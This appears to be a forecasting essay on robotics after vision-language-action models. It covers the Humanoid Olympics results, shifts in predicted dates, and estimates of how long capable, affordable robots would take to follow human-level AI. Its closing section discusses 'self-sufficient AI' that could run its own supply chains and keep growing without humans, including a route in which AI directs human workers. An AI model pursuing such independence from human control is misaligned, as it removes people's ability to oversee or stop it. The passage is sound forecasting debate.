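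Epoch AI cites a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, which ran 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. On nearly all tasks, a pretrained model fine-tuned for the task did at least as well as a model trained only on that task. Every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from a pretrained model.

VLAs mostly learn where to move and learn little about how hard to press. Carolina Parada of Google DeepMind acknowledged this in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026). Roboticists have known for over 40 years how to control force by programming an arm to behave as if a spring and a shock absorber were attached to it:

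F = k(x\* − x) − bv

The force of the arm's push depends on its distance from its target, the stiffness of the imaginary spring, the arm's speed and the damping. If a resting arm is 5 millimetres from its target, a spring of 2,000 newtons per metre presses with 10 newtons, about the weight of a bag of sugar, while a spring of 200 newtons per metre presses with 1 newton. Engineers need detailed knowledge of the task to choose the stiffness, so this approach works well in factories but is hard to extend to homes. Moving slowly can also avoid excessive force, which is partly why robots take so long over delicate work.

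### Results from 2023 to 2026

| Date | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | RT-2, Google DeepMind | 62% success in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor |
| October 2024 | π0, Physical Intelligence | Nearly perfect at folding a T-shirt that starts flat on the table |
| April 2025 | π0.5, Physical Intelligence | After training in about 100 settings, did nearly as well in a new home as a version trained there |
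| November 2025 | π\*0.6, Physical Intelligence | More than twice the output and about half the failures on some of the hardest tasks |
| Early 2026 | Helix 02, Figure | One four-minute task with 61 actions, including walking |
| April 2026 | π0.7, Physical Intelligence | Almost loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, which was not in its training |
| September 2026 | Helix 2.5, Figure | 56% of 420 trials in 30 unfamiliar homes |

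These figures come from the developers' own tests and measure different things. RT-2's robot mostly moved single objects, while some of Figure's trials required a robot to put away a whole room of toys, so the fall from 62% in 2023 to 56% in 2026 does not mean that robots got worse. Google's later robots have also attempted finer work, and Epoch AI reports that one laced a shoe about four times slower than a person.

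The π\*0.6 result is notable because the robot learned from its own attempts as well as from demonstrations. Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence let the robot work, had people correct it by remote control, and trained the model on which actions had turned out better than expected. If output means successful runs per hour, most of the gain probably came from speed. When a robot's failure rate falls from f to f/2, its success rate grows by a factor of

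(1 − f/2) / (1 − f)

which reaches 2 only if the robot originally failed two-thirds of the time. A robot that failed less often than that must also have worked faster to double its output.

Forecasters probably find results from customers more persuasive than laboratory tests. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence reported that a Weave robot running π0.6 at a commercial laundry worked without help 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). A person was therefore in control for about five minutes in every hour, so one operator could look after at most twelve such robots, provided no two needed help at the same time.

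More recent announcements concern how little training a robot needs for a new task. Understanding AI reports that in August 2026 the start-up Generalist announced a model that could complete a new task after one human demonstration. Its rival Skild AI then claimed the same ability from a single video, for tasks of up to ten minutes. If these abilities carry over to ordinary homes, they will matter more for forecasts than another video of a robot doing laundry. Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, cautioned that a robot that can put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip may still be unable to manage one with buckles.

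### The Humanoid Olympics

The best test of expectations came from outside the companies, when the roboticist Benjie Holson published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* in September 2025. It listed fifteen chores, with a bronze, a silver and a gold task in each of five events. Holson later called the list partly a challenge and partly a prediction of what robots would soon be able to do. He chose tasks he thought existing methods could not handle, because the tasks seemed to need a sense of force, many-fingered hands or waterproof parts.

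A winning entry had to be an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot acting autonomously. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson took when he filmed himself doing the chores.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Round-knob push door: IHMC Robotics | Self-closing push door: no winner named | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang up a dress shirt: not done |
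| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key from a keyring: Physical Intelligence |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog-waste bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange by hand: done only with a tool |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off its own gripper: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

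IHMC won the first medal in October 2025, getting through its door in 18 seconds. Holson had expected someone to do this by December. On December 22, Physical Intelligence published ten solutions and an eleventh result, in which its robot peeled an orange with a metal tool. The company doesn't count the orange as a success, so reports credit it with either ten or eleven tasks.

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52%. With partial credit for unfinished attempts, the robots got 72% of the way through a task on average. They took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new data, and the company says it did not try to maximize reliability. It also changed some conditions; for example, its robot picked the key up from a table, while Holson's version starts with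 the keyring dropped into the robot's hand.

Physical Intelligence's robot physically could not do the dress shirt task because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve. Its fingers also could not peel an orange unaided, so it used a forbidden tool. BestHub's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* reports that the Chinese company 星动纪元 later beat Physical Intelligence at the key, sock and orange tasks, peeling the orange in 1 minute 47 seconds instead of 2 minutes 46. The faster time does not show that the newer robot peeled the orange by hand.

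In January 2026 Holson published a harder set of tasks, which includes making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. Two are longer chores, taking out the rubbish and frying an egg, but each takes a person no more than five minutes. After more than seven months, Understanding AI found no announced solution to any task in the set. Figure's trials in September included making beds, which may count as a solution to the bed-making task. The slower progress on the second set suggests that existing models could already do many of the tasks in the first once a company collected a few hours of data.

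### How Holson's forecast changed

Holson told Scientific American for *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, published in the July 2026 issue, that home robots had once seemed to him at least 15 years away. He now thinks they are at least six years away, which means 2032 or later. Both figures are minimums, so he is still more cautious than the Metaculus forecasters who gave a median of 2032 for a reliable household robot. Holson gave the 15-year figure in hindsight.

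The nine-year change looks large given that robots completed the tasks only months earlier than Holson expected. In the interview he recalled expecting some bronze tasks within two months, silver and gold ones in the following six, and the hardest after a year or a year and a half. His original post was more pessimistic about at least one task, the dress shirt, which it put 3 to 10 years away. That forecast may still be right.

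Holson changed his mind because of how the robots succeeded. In a post quoted in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, he wrote that Physical Intelligence had solved the tasks "with pure vision and pincer grippers". If household chores had required new touch sensors and hands, companies would have had to invent those first. That obstacle now appears smaller, so a useful robot could arrive much sooner.

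Bayes' rule shows how a single result can have such a large effect. Let H be the idea that cameras and simple grippers are enough for most chores. Suppose a forecaster gives H a 20% chance, and thinks a company is 50% likely to complete most of the tasks within four months if H is true but only 5% likely if it is false. After the company succeeds, the forecaster should give H a probability of

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 71%

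A second forecaster may expect companies to produce impressive demonstrations whether or not H is true. If they give the result a 50% chance in both cases, their probability of H stays at 20%. This may be roughly why Rodney Brooks remained so sceptical while Holson, who issued the challenge while working at Brooks's company and has since moved to OpenAI, became more optimistic.

Holson still sees reliability and safety as the largest obstacles. He thinks a robot that has learned to turn one sock inside out might fail with a different sock, table or lighting. He also thinks each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data. Two such steps would increase the data needed for one task from nine hours to 900, which would take one operator more than 22 working weeks to collect.

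Holson also compared home robots with Waymo, which had cars driving on roads in 2009 but did not sell him a ride until 2024. The same 15-year delay after Physical Intelligence's demonstrations would mean home robots arrive in about 2040. Holson's minimum is much shorter, at six years. Home robots could progress faster than driverless cars did if mistakes are less dangerous in a home than on a road. But a legged robot can injure someone when it falls, so Holson prefers robots on wheels.

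### Other people who gave dates before and after

Jensen Huang of Nvidia became more optimistic. In March 2025 he predicted that factories would use humanoids widely within five years. In January 2026 he claimed that humanoids would reach human-level ability that year, according to *Media Monitor*'s summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. The second claim concerns a different and much harder milestone, and with less than a month of 2026 left it is almost certainly wrong.

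Brooks did not become more optimistic about dexterity between his 2018 and 2025 predictions, and in 2025 he called the idea that humanoids will be able to step into people's manual jobs "within decades" a fantasy. Elon Musk has pushed back his date for selling Tesla's Optimus robot to outside customers, mainly because of problems with the robot itself.

Forecasting crowds are also divided. Metaculus users became more confident between autumn 2025 and July 2026 that a cheap robot would learn from video before 2030. Manifold traders became less confident about a reliable household robot during 2025, when Physical Intelligence released π0.5 and π\*0.6. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel started after VLAs appeared, so it has no earlier forecasts to compare.

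Some recent forecasts have no earlier version to compare them with. In early 2026 Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, expected humanoids to enter homes in perhaps five to ten years, after they had learned simpler jobs in factories. After interviews with many roboticists, Understanding AI expected the remaining problems to take "many years — maybe even decades" to overcome. Both forecasters had seen what VLAs could do, but their dates may still differ by a decade or more.

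The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026), a briefing published on November 26, is among the more optimistic recent assessments. Its headline adds "sooner than you think", which can't be scored as a forecast because it depends on what the reader expected. The briefing also suggests that homes may be the robots' first destination, which would reverse the order Playter expects.

The magazine's reporting also gives reasons to expect progress to take time. Life.ru, a Russian news site, summarized an Economist article as saying that about 60% of humanoids are used for data collection, research and entertainment, and that weak joints and high prices are obstacles to wider use. Reflex Robotics, one of the companies mentioned, wants its robots' joints to survive 20 million bends. A joint bending once every two seconds for 20 hours a day would reach that number in about 18 months.

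### Reasons not to move a date

A forecaster can accept all of these results and still keep the same forecast date. In *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Newman (2026) argues that demonstration videos are a poor reason to change it, and that outsiders have little other evidence because there is no robot equivalent of ChatGPT that they can try.

Some researchers think vision-language-action (VLA) models are a dead end. Frank Park, who co-wrote a standard robotics textbook, told Quanta Magazine that the approach is "doomed to fail" because the models do not learn the physics of force and acceleration. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said in Davos in January 2026 that none of the companies building humanoid robots knew how to make them smart enough to be useful. On this view, the approach behind the rapid results of 2025 will soon stop improving, so those results are little help in predicting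 when a general household robot will arrive.

Russ Tedrake of MIT disagrees and favours large-scale data collection and large pretrained models. He argues that existing hardware is very capable when a person controls it, so the missing part is better control. Parada takes a position between the two. She was surprised by how much robots could do without sensing force, but thinks that even an internet-sized collection of movement data would probably not be enough.

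Forecasts for driverless cars show the risk of bringing dates forward too far after a few good demonstrations. The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins wrote that robotic manipulation now feels like self-driving did in 2015. That year Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, said he was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence four and a half years later. In 2016 Ford announced that it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. Both had seen real technical progress but badly underestimated how long it would take to handle rare situations.

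### Were VLAs the cause?

The evidence that vision-language-action models (VLAs) made robots better is stronger than the evidence that better robots changed people's forecasts.

Physical Intelligence repeated its Olympic tasks with an ordinary vision-language model, which had learned from images and text but not from the company's broad robot data. After the same kind of task-specific training, the model completed no tasks and averaged only 9% progress. This helps separate the effect of VLAs from that of general AI progress, because knowledge of images and language was not enough by itself. Figure's 30-home test produced a similar gap between the full model and a version that was not pretrained on recordings of people. Both companies were testing their own products, but cheaper or better hardware cannot explain either result because the versions did not differ in hardware.

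Robots have become better at running and dancing because engineers train them to balance through huge numbers of simulated attempts, and because motors developed by Sangbae Kim of MIT let their legs absorb shocks without breaking. At the Beijing humanoid games, the best 100-metre time more than halved between 2025 and 2026. Anyone who moved a forecast for household robots earlier after watching that race was reacting to progress that had little to do with VLAs or with handling objects.

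The simplest robots in commercial use aren't much evidence for VLAs either. Epoch AI points out that purpose-built systems already work well for warehouse picking, delivery and underwater navigation. Someone who counts deployed robots may therefore credit VLAs with work that older methods do.

The second claim is harder to test because several other things changed at the same time. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) observe in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that technologists have been predicting a turning point for robotics since the language-model boom of late 2022. That was before RT-2 and well before π0. Robots also became cheaper and sturdier. In *The Robots Cometh*, Campbell (2026) describes rapidly advancing hardware, led by the Chinese company Unitree. According to It Can Think, Unitree made a profit of 278 million yuan in 2025 and reached a value of $50 billion after its shares began trading.

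Investment may be both a cause and an effect of progress in robotics. Good demonstrations attract money, which pays for more robots and operators, and recordings of their work improve the next model. The Economist expects China to keep its lead in collecting this data but questions the cost. Some companies outside China reportedly pay workers in poorer countries to record their movements with headsets and gloves. Cheap hardware, money and VLAs therefore depend on each other, and a forecaster who reacts to one is partly reacting to all three. The Metaculus forecasters who cited both π0.7 and Chinese mass production as reasons for optimism did not say how much each had contributed.

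The timing of these forecasts is evidence against the idea that progress in chatbots makes people expect everything sooner. Grace's respondents barely changed the date they forecast for the laundry milestone between 2022 and 2023, although ChatGPT came out in between. Manifold's household forecast fell in 2025 while both language models and VLAs were improving, so neither kind of progress outweighed the approaching deadline and traders' doubts about reliability.

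Holson gives the clearest link between VLAs and a changed forecast date, because he described which assumptions had failed and which robots had disproved them. But he is only one person, and he gave a minimum date instead of a median.

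## Estimates of the delay between human-level AI and capable robots

Some forecasters expect capable robots within a few years of AI matching people at mental work, and others expect them to take decades. They disagree less than it appears, because their estimates use different milestones for the start and end of the delay.

The delay begins when AI matches people at mental work, and it can end at any of three later points:

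- Someone builds one robot that can do most manual tasks.
- Robots do those tasks for less than human workers cost.
- There are enough robots to replace most manual labour.

A single machine that could cook, clean and wire a house would reach the first point even if it cost $5 million. The surveys of AI researchers do not measure any of these delays because their 2047 forecast for machines that can do every task already includes physical work.

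Direct estimates are scarce. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, debated Timothy B. Lee of Understanding AI in the magazine Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving gave another estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). The newsletter Second Thoughts gave a shorter one, and the non-profit AI Futures Project wrote a detailed scenario, *AI 2027*. Epoch AI's Denain and Rivière studied how quickly factories could respond if capable robots appeared.

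| Estimate | Starts with | Ends with | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Thoughts | AI that can handle most knowledge work | Highly capable robots | A few years at most |
| Binder | AI that can do people's mental work at a competitive cost | Production of tens of millions of robots | A few years |
| AI 2027 | AI much better than the best people at every mental task (December 2027) | Factories and solar panels spread over prairies and icecaps (2030) | About two and a half years |
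| Denain and Rivière | Robots that can do most manual tasks (end of 2027) | Production of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year | Three years |
| Lee | A working humanoid with all the abilities expected of a person | 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable robots | 10 to 20 years |

Lee's estimate covers a period that begins roughly where the one in Second Thoughts ends, so both could be right. If AI could handle most knowledge work in 2030 and a capable robot appeared in 2033, Lee's estimate would have the number of robots reach 100 million or more between 2043 and 2053. Denain and Rivière chose the end of 2027 as a hypothetical starting date and do not predict capable robots by then. *AI 2027* describes one possible course of events, so its dates are not medians.

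### Better minds or better bodies

Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering require it to predict how objects move and to act in real time. Operating a robot is also a remote job, and 1X already employs people to do it. Under this strict definition, human-level AI could immediately do whatever a person can do through a robot, as long as it reacted fast enough.

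The first capable robot could still arrive later than human-level AI for two reasons. People might call an AI human-level because it excels at writing, programming and mathematics, even though it cannot yet do every remote job. Or the robots' bodies might be too limited to do the work, even with a perfect operator.

Binder thinks robot bodies are already good enough. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers operated by a cable and no sense of touch. Lee, drawing partly on Rodney Brooks's argument about touch, thinks current humanoids are much worse than people at handling objects. Cotra leans towards thinking that robots' minds are the larger problem, as she thinks they were for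 self-driving cars, but says roboticists still disagree about hands.

Binder's examples show that simple hardware can do a lot of skilled work under good control. They are weaker evidence about most manual tasks, since the operator of a remote manipulator can take hours over a job that no person could safely do directly, and an amputee usually still has one hand. Some limits are also purely mechanical, such as Physical Intelligence's gripper being too wide for a shirt sleeve. But a new gripper is a much smaller project than a new science of robot control, so such limits suggest a delay of a few years at most.

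Second Thoughts puts the delay at "a few years at most", with much less argument. A reader pointed out that over a quarter of US output comes from industries that depend on physical labour, and asked how plausible the estimate was. The author admitted having little to say and called the estimate an intuition, based partly on how well the methods behind language models were working in robots.

### Two Metaculus questions, one with a model car

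Metaculus has two long-running questions that seem to isolate the delay between human-level AI and capable robots. Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) concerns software alone. The system must pass a Turing test by seeming human in conversation, do well on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, and learn an old Atari game. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) also requires a robot that can assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or an equivalent.

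| Forecasts from | Weakly general AI | General AI, with model car | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and February 2025 | December 2026 | April 2030 | 3.3 years |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5.7 years |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4.6 years |
| Between July and October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3.2 years |
| Early December 2026 | – | April 2030 | – |

The gap grew by more than two years during 2025 and has since shrunk to about where it began. The forecast date for general AI is also back to April 2030, where it stood almost two years earlier. These movements are small compared with the forecasters' uncertainty. In the most recent pair of forecasts, the middle half of the forecast for general AI runs from March 2028 to October 2036.

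The gap would measure the robot delay only if the model car were the sole difference between the questions. According to Longterm Wiki, the conditions for general AI also include a much harder Turing test, 90% average accuracy on an exam covering many academic subjects, and 90% on a set of programming problems. The exam and the programming problems are unlikely to be obstacles for today's models, but the Turing test might be, which would make the gap overestimate the robot delay. Other features make the gap too short. A robot could assemble a model car years before it could do most other manual tasks. The date for weakly general AI may also be too late, because somebody has to test one system against every condition, and few laboratories have a reason to do that.

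Subtracting one median from another is risky even when the questions match. Suppose a forecaster considers three cases equally likely:

| Case | AI matches people at mental work | First capable robot | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2028 | 2036 | 8 years |
| 2 | 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |
| 3 | 2040 | 2042 | 2 years |

The median dates are 2030 and 2036, six years apart, but the median delay is two years.

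A Metaculus forecast of the time between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence helps show how much of the gap is about robots. The median of 357 forecasters was 28 months. Added to September 2027, the date for weakly general AI, this gives about January 2030, ten months before the date for general AI in the same set of forecasts. A superintelligence should have no trouble with exams or conversation, so the remaining ten months would mostly be due to the model car task. This inference is rough because the two questions have different forecasters and adding medians has the same problem as subtracting them.

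The second forecast concerns assembly alone. In *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, 19 people gave a median of August 2030, four months after the current date for general AI. Unlike the model-car robot, which only has to exist, this robot has to be on sale. Metaculus users therefore seem to expect robots that can do fine assembly at around the same time as general AI, rather than a long delay before the first capable robot.

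### When a robot costs less than a worker

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing labour that costs $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks, or about 1,000 hours of work. This assumes that the robot works around the clock at human speed and never breaks down.

A slower robot can still be a bargain if it lasts. At a third of human speed and 20 hours a day, it would do 1,000 hours' worth of human work in 150 days, and at a tenth of human speed in 500 days. How long it lasts matters more, as a simple formula for the cost of one hour's worth of human work shows:

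c = (P + K) / (H × s)

Here P is the price, K is the cost of repairs, electricity and human help over the robot's life, H is the number of hours it works before it wears out, and s is its speed compared with a person's. Suppose a $30,000 robot works at a third of human speed, lasts a year, or 7,300 working hours, and needs another $10,000 in repairs and help. Its labour costs about $16 per hour of human-equivalent work. If it wears out after a month, that rises to about $150, even with no repairs or help.

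Lee's main objection is durability. He argues that a robot is not worth having, however clever it is, if it has to return to the factory every week because its elbow motor wears down. Lee expects engineers to take a long time to turn an expensive prototype that runs for an hour or two into a machine as durable as a human body. Elon Musk has admitted that Tesla still had to stop Optimus wearing out after a month of use, which suggests that the problem is real.

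Humanoids also have to compete with simpler machines. Lee says that for most tasks, a cheaper and sturdier robot can already do 90% of the work while a person carries parts to it. A humanoid is worth buying only if it costs less than the simpler robot and the person combined, which is harder to achieve than costing less than a person working alone. Companies could therefore automate most manual work before humanoids become good value, though they would still need people to carry parts to the machines.

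Metaculus users give a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot will be available for under $20,000 before 2030. This forecast concerns only price and does not imply that such a robot will be cheaper than a worker.

### From a prototype to 100 million robots

Lee bases the estimate of 10 to 20 years on two cases. Six years before the debate, Lee visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carry lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee thinks they needed no major breakthrough, and suspects that their spread was slowed by the engineering needed for reliability, the labour needed for maintenance, and thin profits. The second case is Waymo, which has working driverless cars but still needs years to build enough of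 them and obtain permits.

Cotra asked whether people should simply extrapolate once robots are as good as human bodies and production doubles every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth is predictable once it starts, but said that improvements in reliability are not. As an example, Lee said that ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly, but nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

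The extrapolation itself is easy to do. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The number of doublings needed to reach 100 million a year is

n = log₂(100,000,000 / 16,000) = log₂(6,250) ≈ 12.6

If Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 shipments in 2026 is right, 10.1 doublings remain from that year.

| Output doubles every | Years from 2025 | 100 million a year, from the 2025 estimate | 100 million a year, from the 2026 forecast |
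|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.3 | 2031 | 2031 |
| 12 months | 12.6 | 2038 | 2036 |
| 24 months | 25.2 | 2050 | 2046 |

The actual doubling time from 2022 to 2025 was six months, but Denain and Rivière consider it a poor guide. Going from hundreds of robots to thousands is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. To fit 12.6 doublings into Lee's 10 to 20 years, output would have to double every 9½ to 19 months, which is fast by the standards of most industries. American fighter aircraft production in the Second World War grew 2.8-fold a year, doubling about every eight months. At that rate, 12.6 doublings would take eight and a half years, which is longer than the war lasted.

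Factories and parts would limit production sooner. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A typical humanoid needs six of one kind, and the world makes about three million of those a year, enough for 500,000 robots if no other industry bought any. Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could increase output 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand for robots surged. Making 100 million humanoids a year would require a 200-fold increase, or more if the robots had hands as complex as Tesla's.

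Because of these limits, Denain and Rivière expect factories to make only 5 to 10 million humanoids a year three years after capable robots appear, even if reducer production expands aggressively. If output then doubled every year, it would reach 100 million a year three or four years later, which is six or seven years after the first capable robots. That is somewhat less than Lee's estimate.

Even making 100 million robots a year might not replace most manual labour, since billions of people do physical work. At a constant rate of production, the number of robots in use eventually settles at yearly output multiplied by their working life. That would be a billion robots if each lasted a decade, but only 100 million if each lasted a year. Durability therefore affects how many robots are in use as well as what their work costs.

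### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière deliberately excluded robots building other robots and assumed that ordinary engineers and managers would be in charge. Binder and the research group Forethought focus on what happens if those assumptions don't hold.

Binder starts from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The aluminium industry, for example, buys electricity, ore and machining, and aircraft makers buy aluminium. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how to calculate the fastest such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. Building factories that fast would be pointless today because there wouldn't be enough workers to staff them. Binder finds that with robots as workers, physical output could double about once a year, or every 20 months if owners reinvested half of it.

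Growth would be slower at first because there are so few robots and automated factories. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, and robot production goes from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. That would overtake Denain and Rivière's central estimate, mainly because investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. A note above a copy of Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), makes the fair criticism that the analysis shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The tables show what industry could do if owners reinvested almost everything and robots could do every job, and neither condition follows from human-level AI alone.

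Forethought's essay *The industrial explosion* adds that growth could speed up as manufacturers learn from experience. It estimates that the number of robots will double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If output at first doubles every 12 months and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the 12.6 doublings take 5.7 years instead of 12.6. If the growth rate doubles only after every five, they take 8.2 years. One reader of the essay expected faster growth because a superintelligence would learn more from each robot it built, while another argued that solar-powered factories could not copy themselves so quickly because of the energy they need.

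In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, economic growth in that scenario still roughly doubles every year, so the project does not think an industrial boom has to wait for superintelligence.

### How much human-level AI could speed up robotics

All of these estimates depend on how much of the work in robotics is mental. AI that matches people at mental work could design grippers, write control software, run simulations and plan factories, and companies could run many copies of it at once. But it could not speed up an ordinary endurance test on a joint or the setting of concrete, and it would still need recordings of physical contact with real objects.

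Suppose a project would take T years with human researchers, and a fraction w of that time goes on tests, construction and other physical waiting. If AI does everything else k times faster, the project takes

T′ = T × (w + (1 − w)/k)

For a ten-year project with w = 0.4 and k = 10, this gives 4.6 years. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave four years. Someone who believes that robots mainly lack good software will choose a low w and expect a delay of months, while someone who worries about motors wearing out will choose a high w and expect a longer delay. Nobody has measured w for robotics, and it could fall if AI runs many tests in parallel or finds designs that need fewer of them.

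The essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. Its examples of "weak links" include computing, where a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. According to the essay, weak links are likely to slow growth even if AI and robots can do every task.

A lack of practical knowledge could also add to the delay. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes and only the machines and textbooks remain. Restarting production might take decades, because thousands of specialists know which settings each machine needs and have never written them down. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because doing so would be very profitable, and expects later systems to learn the rest by trial and error. In an interview with Wiblin, the philosopher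 Toby Ord takes a position between the two, comparing a new superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate. Ord thinks it could need from six months to 20 years to become as competent as a senior employee, depending on the job.

The delay also depends on when human-level AI arrives. Engineers are improving robots regardless, so there would be better robot hands and more factories if AI reached this level in 2045 than if it did in 2028. A forecaster who moves the date for AI five years earlier should therefore usually move the date for robots by less than five years, which makes the delay longer.

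### Doing without people altogether

Cotra and Lee mainly debated a more distant event, which Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. At that point, AI systems would run the mines, power plants, chip factories and robots they depend on, and could keep increasing their numbers even if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance of never happening, with a median estimate of 50 years.

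Lee's median is much later than 10 to 20 years because the last few tasks matter more for this event. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job with specialized machines and hire a person for the rest. That would be enough to replace most manual labour, but the remaining work is spread over mines, forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces all over the world, so a mine in Chile that needs a person for 1% of the work would still need someone on site.

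Binder treats the tasks still left to people as a minor problem. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This argument works for growth if workers move to where they are needed, but AI would not be self-sufficient as long as even one essential task required people.

Cotra and Lee also discussed an easier version, in which AI makes every decision and people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything cost-effectively, but would take tens of millions of people. Cotra thinks thousands could plausibly be enough, alongside millions of robots. Her ten-year estimate for full self-sufficiency also allows for a route without humanoids, in which superintelligent systems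 invent tiny self-replicating machines based partly on biology. Someone who considers that route unlikely should expect a longer wait.
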